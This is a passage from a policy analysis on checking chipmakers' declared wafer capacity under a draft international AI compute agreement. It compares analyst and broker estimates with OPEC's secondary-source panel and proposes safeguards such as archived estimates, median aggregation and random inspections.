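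Estimates would be most useful when a declaration differs greatly from them. If the company declared 100,000 wpm and one analyst estimated 160,000, the same calculation would raise the chance of a hidden 60,000 wpm from 5% to 83%. That result is probably too certain, because large errors are more common in this field than the calculation's bell curve implies. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's AI chips in 2025 was four times the American government's figure, probably in part because the two figures covered different things. Even when the gap is huge, inspectors should therefore first check that the declaration and the estimate use the same definitions.

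### Where they would not

No press or broker estimate could prove a breach, because the informants are mostly anonymous and the accused government could not question them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections need approval from a council that starts with only the United States and China and generally decides by consensus. If approving an inspection required consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own plants and could easily dismiss evidence from unnamed "supply chain sources".

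The estimates are too imprecise to detect small discrepancies. Suppose inspectors suspect that 10,000 wpm is hidden, rather than 30,000, and an analyst estimates 110,000. That estimate raises the probability of hidden capacity from 5% to only 5.6%, and five such estimates with shared sources raise it to 5.8%. A single estimate would need a typical error of about 4,000 wpm to raise the probability to 50%. Estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2024 still differ by up to a quarter.

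But at 16 chips per wafer, 10,000 wafers a month comes to 1.9 million chips a year, while the draft would place any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s under monitoring. Inspectors would therefore need machine counts and production records to find a breach of that size.

Estimates are also weakest where governments are most secretive. Commercial fab databases, which the OECD notes are usually designed for purposes other than policy, are weak on China for this reason. OPEC's panel has the same difficulty with Iran, which declares nothing and whose tankers often sail with their tracking transponders off. The panel still publishes an average for Iran to the nearest thousand barrels, and a reader could easily mistake that precision for accuracy.

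Estimates based on chip sales or company accounts also cannot detect idle capacity, and an agreement that capped production would leave some lines idle on purpose. Similarly, the UAE's oil limit in late 2024 would have kept about 40% of ADNOC's capacity out of use, and counting tankers could not have measured the unused part. Scher and colleagues worry most about spare capacity, since a government could use it to make chips quickly after leaving the agreement. Inspectors would need site visits or evidence about equipment to find idle lines.

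### How declarations and estimates would affect each other

Once a chipmaker had published an official capacity figure, analysts would have little reason to keep estimating its capacity from scratch. OPEC's panel has already moved this way with Saudi Arabia, which reports its output to an international database about two months late. Mollet and Al Muhanna found that panel members increasingly accepted the Saudi figures and used them to check their own. The 0.1% gap between Saudi Arabia's declared and assessed output in 2025 may therefore reflect trust in the official data as much as independent confirmation.

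In the worked example, an independent estimate of 100,000 wpm would match the declaration and reduce the chance of a hidden 30,000 wpm from 5% to 1.7%. If the analyst had copied the declaration, the chance would still be 5%. Partial copying is harder to notice. An analyst whose own evidence pointed to 130,000 might average that with the official figure and publish 115,000. Because 115,000 is equally far from 100,000 and 130,000, inspectors who took it at face value would learn nothing from it, even though the analyst had evidence of a breach.

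Companies and governments would also have reasons to influence the estimates once inspectors paid attention to them. A chipmaker that wanted low estimates could tell its equipment makers to expect fewer orders, buy machines through other companies or forbid its suppliers to talk, as DigiTimes reported TSMC did with its panel packaging. A rival government might give reporters inflated numbers in the hope of sending inspectors into a competitor's plant. Analysts could repeat misleading information from either source in good faith.

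OPEC's panel is exposed to this too. Platts, for example, interviews officials at oil ministries and national oil companies, who work for the governments whose output it estimates. These interviews give the panel better information than tracking tankers alone would, but they also give those governments a way to influence the estimates.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to collect the estimates early. A neutral body could buy the main subscription databases and broker reports and store dated copies before negotiators agreed on what to declare, ideally before serious talks began. Companies could no longer influence those estimates, and analysts could not have copied them from the declarations. The archive would become outdated as plants expanded, so it would be most useful for checking the first declarations.

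Inspectors could also use the archived estimates to test the analysts' accuracy. Once they had counted the machines at the first few plants, they would know the true capacity there and could compare it with the estimates. The comparison would give them each publisher's typical error and, with enough plants and dates, the correlation between publishers' errors, which outsiders cannot measure properly for CoWoS now. They could then replace the 20,000 and the 0.7 in the worked example with measured values. The results might not apply to a secretive country or to a plant the analysts knew less about.

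Inspectors with access to analysts' raw notes could see how many informants each figure relied on, when the analysts spoke to them, and whether the informants described machines or output. Firms would resist this, because their contacts are their main asset and an informant who feared exposure might stop talking. Some informants may also have broken confidentiality agreements. As a compromise, each publisher could give its list of informants to a neutral auditor, who would tell inspectors only how many names the lists had in common. Even that would help inspectors judge how correlated the estimates are, which strongly affects the result.

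Published methods would be easier to obtain, and the oil trade offers a model. Platts and Argus also assess oil prices, and that work is subject to principles from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators. The principles call for price agencies to publish their methods, record how they reached each price, manage conflicts of interest and have an outside auditor check that they comply. Mollet and Al Muhanna point out that the principles do not cover the agencies' production estimates. Still, in 2018 Platts and Argus were the only two of the panel's six members with published documents on their methods, which suggests that regulating their price assessments may have made them more open about their production estimates.

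Similar rules for capacity estimates could require publishers to state whether a figure was for capacity or output, whose plants it covered and which other publications it drew on. Staff could also have to disclose their shareholdings. The rules would probably have to be a condition for joining an official panel, since no regulator could impose them on every newsletter and forum that repeats a number. Small firms might decide that the work was not worth the paperwork, leaving a panel of a few large publishers with even more sources in common.

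The monitored states should not be able to remove panel members whose figures they dislike, as OPEC+ can. Taking the median of the panel's estimates, rather than the average, would limit the effect of one false estimate. If five analysts estimate 130,000 wpm and a sixth, misled by a planted story, estimates 70,000, the average falls to 120,000 but the median stays at 130,000. The median does not help if the story misleads most of the panel, so inspectors could also choose some visits at random. A company that had kept every estimate low could then still be inspected.
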